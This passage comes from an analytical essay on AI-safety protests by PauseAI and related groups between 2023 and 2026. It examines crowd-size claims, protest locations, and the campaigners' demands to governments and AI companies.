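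On 13 May 2024, a week before the second AI summit, in Seoul, PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries. Gordon saw about 20 protesters outside the science and technology ministry in London (*Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, 2024). Jones reported around 20 in Parliament Square on 9 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. PauseAI also held protests in other countries around then, including Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but attendance figures for those protests do not appear to be public.

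Stop AI, a San Francisco group that wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, also held a protest outside OpenAI on 22 February 2025, over the death of the whistleblower Suchir Balaji. Its event page (Stop AI, 2025) lists 75 people as having gone, but this figure is the number who registered. If three quarters of them came, as one reader estimated for a PauseAI protest that June, about 56 people were there.

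That June protest, outside Google DeepMind on the 30th, matters most to the claim that King's Cross was the largest, because it has the highest attendance figures of any earlier protest. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* predicted more than 100 people, and Foot repeated the forecast in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* three days before the protest. But Business Insider counted about 60, the reader who questioned Miller's figures for February counted about 75, and Transformer later described the crowd as a few dozen.

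PauseAI probably could not have brought out even 60 people in London on an ordinary weekday evening at the time. The same month, it ran its first training conference in the city, for about 60 volunteers from around the world. Islington Tribune's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reported that one protester, Louis Bergman, had flown in from Philadelphia. Miller has said that people sign up for a conference more readily than for a protest, so the chapter schedules the two close together and sends people from one to the other. If half of the volunteers stayed for the protest, they made up half of the crowd that Business Insider counted.

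Protests in the following months are harder to compare. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office, and Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in support, as he explained in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. A head count treats each hunger striker the same as someone who joins a march for a few minutes. PauseAI also protested in Amsterdam in December and outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 February 2026, five days before the King's Cross march.

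The table below gives the best figure for each protest. "Unknown" means that no head count appears to be public.

| Date | Place | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–22 May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| 20 May 2023 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Unknown | PauseAI |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 | Volpicelli |
| June to August 2023 | London (four protests), New York, Melbourne, The Hague | Unknown | PauseAI |
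| 29 September 2023 | Meta, San Francisco | Unknown | PauseAI |
| 21 October 2023 | San Francisco | 30 to 40 | Attendee, commenting on *TOMORROW* |
| 21 October 2023 | London | Unknown, probably under 50 | Inferred from *One year of PauseAI UK* |
| 21 October 2023 | Boston, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa, Copenhagen | Unknown | *TOMORROW* |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | Unknown, a "small group" | The Oxford Scientist |
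| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | Dozens | VentureBeat |
| 13 May 2024 | London | About 20 | Gordon |
| 13 May 2024 | Twelve other countries | Unknown | Gordon |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square, London | About 20 | Jones |
| February 2025 | Other countries, for the Paris summit | Unknown | PauseAI |
| 22 February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco (Stop AI) | Unknown, 75 registered | Stop AI |
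| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | About 60 | Business Insider |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, London | One hunger striker at each | *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind* |
| December 2025 | Amsterdam | Unknown | PauseAI |
| 23 February 2026 | European Parliament, Brussels | Unknown | PauseAI |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | 200 to 350 at the peak | Range of the better estimates |

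### A record every time

In October 2023, PauseAI supporters advertised the largest AI safety protest to date, and Foot (2023), in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, told readers in London to expect the group's "biggest protest yet". In June 2025, PauseAI promised that its protest outside Google DeepMind would be its biggest to date, and PauseAI (2025) described it the same way afterwards. On the sign-up page for the King's Cross march, PauseAI again said it expected a record.

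The organisers made all three announcements before anyone could have counted the crowd, so the claims need checking against the actual turnout. The announcements helped to recruit people, since many would rather join a historic protest than a small one outside an office. The claims could still be true. The June 2025 protest could have been PauseAI's biggest at a single site even though turnout fell about 40% short of the forecast.

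PauseAI also measured its records in different ways. In October 2023 it added up protests in seven cities across six countries, or possibly eight cities, since its press release for that day also lists Berlin (PauseAI, 2023). In June 2025 it counted the people outside one office. By the October method, the June protest may not have been a record. San Francisco alone had 30 to 40 people in 2023, and the other six cities very probably had the about four or five each needed to bring the day's total above the 60 that Business Insider counted in June 2025.

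PauseAI's *About Us* calls the Paris summit protests larger than the thirteen-country protest of May 2024 and mentions the two African countries that joined. The reported turnout in London was about 20 both times, so "larger" may refer mainly to the number of countries.

Those two figures also contradict Miller's claim, in PauseAI's press release on the day of the King's Cross march, that "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last". On the press counts, London's protest in February 2025 was no bigger than the one in May 2024. If at least one British protest drew 30 or 40 people in 2023, as his own "fewer than 50" implies, then turnout had fallen by February 2025. Miller probably meant the overall trend, but anyone who takes the sentence literally will think the growth was steadier than it was.

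The King's Cross march was clearly larger than every earlier single-site PauseAI protest for which a figure exists. Even the lowest credible estimate, about 200, is twice the crowd that PauseAI had hoped for at its June 2025 protest. The protests with no figure are unlikely to have been larger, because PauseAI's leaders had good reason to publicise a crowd of several hundred in Amsterdam or Brussels, and they named the June 2025 protest as the biggest in their list of milestones.

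It is less certain that the King's Cross march was larger than the international protest days when all their cities are added together. London had 20 protesters on 13 May 2024, so if 300 people marched in King's Cross, the other twelve countries would have needed an average of 23 each to match it. That seems too many, given Miller's statement that London has consistently held larger protests than any other city. If only 200 people marched in King's Cross, the average falls to 15, which is unlikely for places like Norway but conceivable. Miller's statement isn't entirely reliable either, since Brussels had five protesters in the same week of May 2023 that London had two.

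### "Focused exclusively on the risks of AI"

PauseAI's claim to a record depends even more on which other protests the march is compared with. In his review, Miller calls it the largest ever protest "focused exclusively on the risks of AI", the same wording as on the sign-up page, but near the start he calls it simply the largest AI protest in the world. In its press release, PauseAI calls it the largest protest "focused specifically on AI", under a headline about AI safety.

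Other people described the march differently. Evans heard the host of the opening rally call it the "largest anti-robot march ever", and the volunteer from Extinction Rebellion UK called it the biggest ever protest about the use of AI. Transformer, the only one of the three without a stake in the march, said it was the biggest AI protest to take place in the UK. That claim is much easier to defend because it doesn't require knowing what happened in Los Angeles or Mexico City.

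PauseAI has also given different attendance figures for its record. Its press release gave more than 300 marchers, but a one-sentence summary in its list of web pages gives around 500, which was Pull the Plug's figure for the whole day. This makes PauseAI look less careful than Miller's "around 300" suggests.

The word "exclusively" matters most to the claim because it rules out the largest competing events. In 2023 two American unions went on strike partly over AI. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work in May, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, joined them in July. The writers wanted limits on studios' use of AI to write scripts. The actors wanted studios to get their consent and pay them before using digital copies of them. Both unions were also fighting over pay, especially for work shown on streaming services.

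The strikers were spread across many workplaces over several months, and most were not on a picket line on any given day, so their numbers can't be compared directly with the turnout at a march. But some of the unions' rallies in Los Angeles drew thousands of people, many times more than King's Cross. The February march was therefore not the largest protest in which people objected to AI.

Leaving the strikes out of a record for protests about AI is still reasonable, because the writers would probably have gone on strike over streaming pay even if ChatGPT had never appeared. The King's Cross march would not have happened without AI. Whether a protest would have happened without AI is a fairer test than whether the protesters talked only about AI, since people at protests nearly always talk about other issues too.

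By that test, though, some workers' protests may have been larger. SAG-AFTRA began another strike in July 2024, against video game companies, with AI protections as the main unresolved issue. A single picket of more than 350 people would have been larger than the King's Cross march, and the union had many times that number of members in Los Angeles. In June 2025, animators protested against generative AI at the Annecy film festival in France, with the support of more than 20 unions and other labour groups. The following month, voice actors in Mexico City demanded rules on voice cloning. Proving PauseAI's claim to the record would require head counts for all of these protests.

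If the illustrators who came to King's Cross count towards the record, a protest made up entirely of workers with much the same complaint, such as the animators in Annecy, ought to count as a rival. PauseAI could reply that these workers were defending their jobs and not protesting about "the risks of AI", but that would be an awkward argument, because losing work to AI is one of the risks it campaigns on.

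### Data centres

Protests against data centres are harder to classify. People who live near a planned site may object to its noise, water use or load on the electricity grid, and might object just as strongly to a large factory. Some don't care what the computers are for. But developers are building many of these sites because of AI, so without it there would be fewer to protest against.

Some of these protests also had other targets. In July 2025 people demonstrated in Pittsburgh against a summit about building AI data centres in Pennsylvania, and police in riot gear dispersed them. President Trump was speaking at the summit, and judging by the signs, many people were there to oppose him and large corporations in general, so the protest was not really about AI alone. Protests against Palantir and Microsoft over their contracts with the Israeli military are also partly about AI, but their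 main subject is the war in Gaza.

It is less clear whether the King's Cross march was larger than the demonstrations that Global Action Plan coordinated around the UK the same weekend, because Transformer didn't say how many people attended them. They took place at several sites, so each was probably smaller than the King's Cross march. But PauseAI added up several sites in October 2023, and by that method the march might not have been the largest AI protest in Britain that weekend.

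PauseAI can't easily dismiss these demonstrations as about something else. Marchers and invited speakers at King's Cross also raised data centres and corporate power, and Global Action Plan supported the march. If "exclusively" rules out people who are mainly worried about data centres or the power of technology companies, it also rules out part of the King's Cross crowd.

One way to compare the protests is to count only people who came because of advanced AI and the danger of losing control over it. PauseAI probably brought between 120 and 180 of the February marchers, though not all of them will have had that as their main worry. Even so, 120 is well above the 60 to 75 people who protested at Google DeepMind the previous June, some of whom also had other worries. King's Cross was therefore probably the largest gathering of safety campaigners until then, even without counting Pull the Plug's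 supporters.

The claim that the whole crowd set a record also holds if it covers only single protests by groups formed to campaign against the development or unchecked use of AI. That category excludes protests by unions and local residents, and the largest known earlier protest in it drew about 75 people.

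## Where the protests were held, and why

The February 2026 King's Cross march was larger than earlier protests by groups formed to campaign about AI, but campaigners had already targeted most of the same companies. They had protested outside Google DeepMind in London and outside offices of OpenAI and Meta in San Francisco. Unlike the earlier protests, the King's Cross march visited several companies in one march.

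### Companies, governments and summits

PauseAI's protests have mostly targeted the offices of AI companies, governments and parliaments, or international AI safety summits. Its list of early protests has 15 entries, from May 2023 to February 2024. Four were at company offices: Google DeepMind's in London, Microsoft's in Brussels and, twice, OpenAI's in San Francisco. One was at Parliament Square, one at the UN building in New York, and one at Bletchley Park during the first AI summit.

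Another protest was at University College London, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was speaking during a world tour. The protesters wanted to confront the company, but they went to Altman's talk instead of its office. For the remaining seven protests, PauseAI gives only a place or the words "International protest".

One of those seven was Elmore's protest outside Meta in September 2023, so it counts as a protest at a company office. The Dutch protest that August was in The Hague, the seat of the Dutch government. Its organisers may well have wanted to reach politicians, but that is a guess, so the table below lists it under "unknown". The right-hand column also covers PauseAI's six later protests, up to and including King's Cross. Two of these were the protests for the Seoul and Paris summits, which PauseAI counts among its milestones.

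| Target | PauseAI's early list | With Meta and the later protests added |
|---|---|---|
| Company offices | 4 | 7 |
| Governments, parliaments and the UN | 2 | 3 |
| International summits | 1 | 3 |
| A company head's talk at a university | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 15 | 21 |

Half of the 14 protests with a known target were aimed at company offices. That proportion is rough, because a protest in thirteen countries counts once, and so does a table with a banner in London. Some protests could also be classed as targeting either a summit or a government. Before the Seoul summit, PauseAI's London supporters went to the science ministry, and before the Paris summit they went to Parliament Square. In London, at least, these were protests against the British government that happened to coincide with a summit elsewhere.

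In May 2023, PauseAI's supporters went to the offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft within five days, but those offices were in three cities on two continents. In February 2026, the King's Cross marchers reached four offices on foot in one afternoon.

### King's Cross and Brussels

The march could stop at several companies because their London offices are close together. OpenAI's is on Pentonville Road, a short walk from King's Cross station. Google DeepMind's is in Pancras Square, beside the station, and Meta and Google have offices nearby. PauseAI told people signing up that all the big technology companies were in the area. A short route also suited an event that was open to families and had speeches at every stop.

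In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller argues that Britain matters more than other middle-sized powers partly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and OpenAI and Anthropic have their second-largest offices there. But Altman works in San Francisco, and probably no one at OpenAI's London office, which Transformer called "discreet", could have committed the company to a pause.

The route also didn't match PauseAI's main demand very well. PauseAI wanted every company head to support a pause in principle, but it singled out Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already said he would support one. Yet the march stopped twice at Google offices and not at Anthropic. The route suited Pull the Plug better, because that group objects to the power of a few American technology companies, and Google and Meta are two of the biggest. When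 campaigners marched in San Francisco that July, Sloan walked with them from OpenAI's office in Mission Bay to Anthropic's headquarters, so that march visited both companies PauseAI had singled out.

The location of PauseAI's demonstration in Brussels, five days before the London march, suited its demand much better. PauseAI scheduled it for a Monday afternoon in the Place du Luxembourg, two minutes' walk from the entrance to the European Parliament, and planned for demonstrators to call on the EU to start negotiations for a global treaty. It also planned to include a large black box to symbolise how opaque frontier AI is.

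Earlier that day, PauseAI had held a conference inside the parliament, where the speakers included Brando Benifei, the main architect of the EU's AI Act. So some of the politicians the demonstrators wanted to persuade had already met them and could at least raise the demand with colleagues. Success in Brussels would only have been a first step, because the EU can't stop American or Chinese companies from training models in their own countries.

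The London marchers walked past company offices and did not go to Westminster, a couple of miles away. But the coalition addressed its official statement to the British government, MLex reported, and PauseAI complained in its press release that the government had brought in no new AI safety legislation and had not even held a consultation.

### Hunger strikes and blocked doors

Other campaigners have stayed outside the companies' offices for much longer than an afternoon. On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and began a hunger strike, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). He gave a security guard in the lobby a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and planned to continue until Amodei agreed. Nearly two weeks later, Anthropic still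 hadn't publicly responded. Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike for 14 days in 2022, to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency.

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind a few days after Reichstadter began his, and Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi appealed to the company's employees, managers and directors in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*. After fainting, he stopped on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued.

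A hunger strike puts pressure on a company by making it look callous if it does nothing. That works badly if few people are watching, and a company that believes it is in a race for the most powerful technology in history is unlikely to drop out because three outsiders refuse to eat. Trazzi answered that he had asked for much less, a public statement from Hassabis that DeepMind would halt if all the other major companies did. He also said that employees of Google, DeepMind and Meta had offered him support in the street. A protester is much more likely to meet employees by sitting outside their office on working days than by marching on a Saturday.

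The San Francisco group Stop AI has gone further by blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested some of its members. The court case gave the group another chance at publicity in November 2025, when the San Francisco public defender's office served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage.

PauseAI stays within the law. It discussed the King's Cross march with the police beforehand and obtained police authorisation for the Brussels demonstration. This policy suits its supporters, many of whom are new to protest and might stay at home if they expected arrests. Though lawful, the King's Cross march held up three lanes of traffic and probably inconvenienced more people than a blocked door at OpenAI would have, but they were drivers and bus passengers rather than OpenAI's staff.

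PauseAI has another reason to keep its distance from Stop AI. In late 2025 Stop AI expelled one of its founders, who then disappeared. The group feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed. PauseAI had no part in this, but a politician who sees a crowd outside an AI company may not know which group is protesting.

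### Whether companies respond to pressure

*Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* makes a fair point about the march passing closed offices. PauseAI had already tried protesting when offices were open. In February 2024 protesters met OpenAI's employees as they left work, and the June 2025 protest outside Google DeepMind was on a Monday. Both crowds were much smaller than the one at King's Cross. More people are free on a Saturday, so organisers have to choose between a large crowd and an audience of employees.

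The march at least got the attention of the companies' security staff. At Meta, guards lined up across the entrance when Evans and the other marchers arrived. This shows only that Meta wanted to secure its entrance.

More seriously, PauseAI's own global head, Fournes, doubts that companies respond to pressure, even though he spoke outside Google DeepMind in February. There are good reasons to agree with him. PauseAI itself argues that no company can realistically stop alone. Customers have little influence over the companies either. OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022 and carried on because its backers were investing in future models, not that year's profits. Many people use AI for free, so a boycott would cost the companies little, and AI is now part of so many products that it is hard to avoid.

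Pressure has worked on narrower demands, such as ending Google's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. After Google's involvement became public in March 2018, about 3,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing it, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Google also publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. According to Fortune (2026), it quietly removed that promise from its website in February 2025, and DeepMind workers seeking union recognition in London in May 2026 asked for it to be restored.

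Google's promise lasted less than seven years, and the company made it because of its own employees, whose work it needed. Protesters have no work to withhold, but they might persuade employees who do. That is another reason to protest on a weekday, when employees are more likely to be at the office.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test its models rigorously and be open about the process. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, safety experts looked for the testing report and found none, according to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025). PauseAI therefore chose DeepMind as the target of its June 2025 protest.

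In August, PauseAI UK followed the protest with an open letter to Hassabis signed by more than 60 British politicians. TIME's article about the letter established that Google had not let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examine Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later, Google gave the Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller calls this notable but does not directly claim credit. The timing is consistent with the pressure having worked, though Google may have planned to give access anyway. If pressure made the difference, the politicians and the TIME article probably contributed more than the crowd outside the office.

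PauseAI also counts Hassabis's support for a pause in principle as a win. He gave it when a journalist asked him, and *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a participant's account, quotes his answer from memory as "I think so". His answer was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but weaker, and it required nothing of Google unless every rival stopped too. Protesters may have made journalists more likely to ask the question. Neither concession slowed the development of a model.

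The need for publicity doesn't explain much about the choice of King's Cross, because protests in Westminster get into the newspapers too. A protest outside a company's office can still be useful even if the company ignores it, since newspaper readers who see a crowd outside OpenAI's office understand at once whom the protest is against. Miller lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the march.

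Protesters might also discourage people from taking jobs at AI companies, which would slow development if enough good researchers stayed away. Some people have left the industry because of the dangers. Fournes did, and the full-time volunteer who defended the march against the disappointed participant gave up AI research and development to work for PauseAI. Nobody seems to have measured whether protests affect such decisions. The tactic could backfire, because it will mostly deter people who already worry about extinction, and the companies may fill those jobs with people who don't.

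### The precedent of genetically modified crops

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s is a more encouraging precedent. Like AI, GM crops were a new technology backed by powerful companies that had not yet caused a disaster. Small protests got a lot of attention, including one in which a group dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the American company that led the industry. Marches of tens of thousands seem to have played no part. Even so, opposition to GM technology in Britain rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999, and in June 1999 the EU in effect stopped approving new GM crops.

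Campaigners against GM food succeeded partly by putting pressure on companies other than the seed makers. Friends of the Earth used leaflets and the press to get supermarkets to drop GM food. Iceland, a British chain, agreed in March 1998, and other large European supermarkets and food manufacturers followed in the spring of 1999. Supermarkets lost little by dropping GM food, since shoppers gained almost nothing from it, while keeping it could drive customers away. Monsanto could not give up GM crops so easily, nor could OpenAI or Google DeepMind give up frontier AI. The nearest equivalents to the supermarkets would be the businesses and public bodies that buy AI models, and the King's Cross march stopped at none of them.

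The supermarkets also acted fairly late. Several European countries had begun banning GM crops in 1997, soon after mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had made people uneasy about what scientists and farmers were doing. In many countries the campaigners had allies in government, such as Green parties. Each country could also keep GM crops out of its own fields, whereas a country that banned frontier AI development at home would still face any danger from models built elsewhere, which is why PauseAI wants a treaty.

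Some of the crop campaigners also broke the law, by destroying crops in experimental fields. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The halt in approvals must explain part of that fall, because a company has less reason to test a crop it can't sell. But the destruction also made trials more expensive, and one British wheat trial needed £180,000 of extra security. PauseAI rules out anything of the kind. Stop AI's blockades don't have the same effect, because blocking an office door doesn't interrupt training in a data centre.

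The crop campaign is good evidence that small protests can matter. It is much weaker evidence for protesting outside AI companies, because the governments and supermarkets gave way but the seed companies did not.

### Back to Downing Street

London campaigners took their protests to the government again in mid-September 2026, when PauseAI UK demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street, where the prime minister lives and works. Foot dates this to Tuesday 15 September, while IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) puts a protest there on the Wednesday, so either there were two protests or one of the reporters got the day wrong. A few days earlier Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had said he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

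That warning probably made Downing Street a better target. Campaigners had less need to make the companies admit the danger when one of the companies' own researchers was describing it in public. Ministers were also starting to respond. On the Tuesday, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" and was ready to work with other countries, so campaigners at the gates could ask what the government meant to do.

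PauseAI UK had already imagined something similar. The two scenarios in Miller's review involve protests in Westminster, not at a company's office. In one, an alarming AI incident leads to daily protests outside Downing Street until the prime minister opens negotiations for a pause. In the other, a million people march.

Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion also chose Downing Street. Both Mills and Kumar (2026), in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, report that the groups marched there from the BBC's Broadcasting House on 5 December. On its sign-up page, Pull the Plug had called on the government to listen to the people and regulate AI, and only the government could set up the binding citizens' assemblies the group wanted. Neither report mentions a stop at a technology company, but the marchers carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to Whitehall.

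## What the protesters asked for

Between 2023 and 2026, PauseAI's protests grew, but its immediate demands became smaller. It first asked governments for a worldwide treaty, and by the King's Cross march it was asking the heads of AI companies for a public statement. Its long-term goal, a halt to frontier development until the technology is safe, stayed the same.

| Date | Demand | Who would have to act |
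|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | A treaty, an international agency, and no training of models stronger than GPT-4 without a guarantee of safety | All UN member states |
| June 2025 | Prompt safety reports that name outside testers | Google |
| September 2025 | A statement that DeepMind will halt if the other major companies agree to | Demis Hassabis |
| February 2026 | Public support for a pause in principle | The head of every AI company |
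| February 2026 | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI | The British government |

Trazzi made the September 2025 demand during his hunger strike, and the citizens' assemblies were Pull the Plug's idea. The others came from PauseAI.

### A treaty for every country to sign

After the first AI summit, PauseAI proposed that the next ones should produce a treaty for every UN member state to sign. Developers would need approval from a new international agency to release an AI model or to start a training run above a certain size. PauseAI gave the example of a billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. A limit that low would have covered models that were already obsolete, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019.

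The more important limit, which was much higher, would have barred anyone from training a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless they could guarantee its safety. Nobody knows how to guarantee that, so this would have been a ban in practice until the science improved. Gordon described a softer demand at the May 2024 protests, that development could continue if companies first let outsiders thoroughly evaluate their models. A model can pass an evaluation and still be dangerous in ways the testers missed. But Gordon linked to PauseAI's own proposal, so she may have been summarising it loosely.

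In October 2023, PauseAI made different requests of different groups. It asked policymakers to stop companies from building a superintelligence, using rules and hardware restrictions that would apply before training began. It asked the politicians and company heads invited to the summit to put safety before economic growth. It asked companies only to be "vocal about supporting a pause in principle", a request that PauseAI made its main demand at King's Cross more than two years later.

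The British government had already turned down the larger request. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, had called a pause "premature" and said he did not expect "hard controls" to come out of the meeting.

A pause also freezes AI at the level it has reached when the pause starts. In 2023 that would have been GPT-4. By 2026 AI systems were far more capable, so on the campaigners' own view of the danger, the same demand offered less protection each year that governments ignored it.

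### Google's late safety report

The June 2025 demands were much more modest. On 25 March that year, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free without publishing anything about its safety tests. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the release was "experimental" and that a safety report would come with the full launch, according to TIME. But Google had already offered the model to its hundreds of millions of free users. It published a short report 22 days after the release and a longer one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them.

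PauseAI accused Google of breaking two of the promises it made at the Seoul summit. One was to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". That wording gives companies wide discretion, and PauseAI said only that Google had violated its spirit. The other was to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments were involved in testing. This second accusation is much stronger, because Google could have kept the promise by admitting that no government had tested the model before its release. Instead, Google didn't answer when Fortune asked directly on 9 April whether the UK AI Security Institute was involved.

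Fortune (2025) also pointed to Google's earlier promise, made at the White House in July 2023, to publish a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the best existing ones.

For its protest outside DeepMind, PauseAI asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which governments and outside groups had tested each model and when. Google could have done all of this alone without delaying any model much. PauseAI conceded that existing models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but it worried that a company that ignored its promises while the risks were low would still ignore them once the risks were high.

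Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the open letter of 29 August made the same three requests. Its signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. Croft compared Google to a car maker that releases a vehicle and asks the public to report back when the brakes fail.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Other companies had fallen short too. Elon Musk's xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Miller told TIME that PauseAI had focused on Google because it was nearby.

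### Whether the letter changed anything

The letter's clearest effect came on the day it was published. In April, Google had not told Fortune whether the Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, it told TIME that the Institute had received the model, but only after its release, and that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME asked because of the letter, so PauseAI UK can fairly claim some credit for the answer.

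The case for a link to Gemini 3 Pro is weaker. Google released that model in November, less than three months after the letter. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, the company said it had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI" (the Institute), but it didn't say how early.

Google had worked with the Institute long before PauseAI complained. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the company had been testing its most capable models with the Institute since November 2023. If that testing normally took place before release, Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception and Google simply went back to its usual practice. Google also had a legal reason to take more care over testing, because the EU's obligations for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, four weeks before the letter.

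The letter may still have helped, since being criticised by 60 politicians for skipping a step gave the company a good reason not to skip it again. But the only evidence is that the early access came after the letter, and there are at least two other plausible explanations.

Google only partly met PauseAI's requests. It published its safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in the same month as the model, a clear improvement on its timing in the spring. The launch announcement again named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. But Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to the people who tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks only as "third party evaluator(s)", and says that outside testers worked on an earlier version of the model. PauseAI had wanted names and exact dates for each release. Google does not appear to have published a timetable for future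 reports or adopted PauseAI's definition of deployment.

### How a pause in principle would work

Trazzi went on hunger strike in September 2025 to get DeepMind to promise that it "will halt the development of frontier AI models" if all the other major companies agreed to do so (*Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*). Stop The AI Race describes this as the main demand of its own DeepMind protest that September, presumably the same one. The group organised a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026 and put the demand to Musk, Altman and Amodei that month.

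PauseAI's wording for King's Cross also called for an international treaty, with independent auditors to monitor whether each company and country honoured it. Trazzi had asked for a promise about what one company would do once its rivals agreed. PauseAI's request for support for a treaty is easier for a company head to grant and commits the company to less.

PauseAI's sign-up page was also inconsistent about who had to make the statement. It first asked for the heads of the top three companies, which it took to be Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and then for the head of every AI company. The pause itself would have to include "every other player". That must cover Chinese companies, and arguably government laboratories too, but PauseAI didn't define a player or say which developers were small enough to be exempt.

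The auditors are essential because a company that stopped would need to know that its rivals had stopped too. PauseAI did not say who would appoint them or what they would inspect. They could probably detect the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips in data centres that are hard to hide. They would have much more trouble detecting a few researchers working out how to train a better model with fewer chips.

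The demand sets no start date for the pause and names no dangerous capability that would trigger it. If the head of every company said, "I would pause if all the others did," they would keep their word by all stopping the next day. They would also keep it by all carrying on as before, because the condition would never be met. Somebody has to decide when the pause starts, and in PauseAI's plan governments do that through the treaty. The statements are meant to help bring about the treaty, but they only take effect once it exists.

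Companies' statements that they would stop if others did could still be useful. If two companies would both rather stop than race, but each fears being the only one to stop, learning what the other wants is a real step forward. They would then need to check that both comply. Such statements won't help if one company would prefer to keep going after its rival stopped, because it would then win. But the heads of both kinds of company can say the same thing, because it commits them to almost nothing until everyone else agrees.

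Agreeing to the demand would constrain company heads slightly. One who had publicly backed a pause would look foolish lobbying against a treaty to enforce it, and investors might want an explanation. A refusal would also be revealing, because company heads often blame competition for the speed of development, and one who wouldn't stop even if every competitor did could no longer use that excuse. This seems to be the best argument for the demand. But if the aim is to get a treaty, campaigners could have asked for a stronger commitment, such as each company head publicly asking their own government to start negotiating one.

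### Hassabis's answer at Davos

Hassabis gave his answer in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg on 20 January 2026, according to *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). The writer Robert Wright quoted the exchange in his newsletter, and *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces it. Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause.

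"I think so," Hassabis replied. "I've been on record saying what I'd like to see happen."

He said he would like to see an international version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The best scientists would work together there on the last steps towards artificial general intelligence, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. Under this plan, work on the technology would continue, but more carefully. He also said that a pause would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

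PauseAI wrote "one down, two to go" on its sign-up page and said it shouldn't take long to win over the next company head. But Wright thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected the other companies to agree any time soon.

Both reactions are reasonable. Chang asked Hassabis a clear question, and he said yes, though hesitantly. But the question included only part of PauseAI's condition, that everyone else would pause, and left out the auditors and the treaty. Hassabis himself brought up the need for international agreement, as a reason a pause would be difficult. He had apparently held these views for some time, so his answer is weak evidence that protesters changed his mind.

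The other two companies had made similar-sounding statements. According to Stop The AI Race, Amodei also said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only people in the race. Others were in the race too, so this committed him to even less. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing if another laboratory gets close to artificial general intelligence first, but that laboratory would carry on, so the promise has little to do with a pause.

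Stop The AI Race also says that in February 2026, the month of the march, Anthropic quietly dropped a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. That commitment had not depended on what any other company did, and it might have required far more of Anthropic than the promise marchers wanted from Amodei, which required almost nothing.

### An assembly to decide for everyone

Pull The Plug asked for assemblies, which it describes as "juries of ordinary people, informed by experts". This demand has a practical advantage over PauseAI's, because one government could meet it without waiting for any other country.

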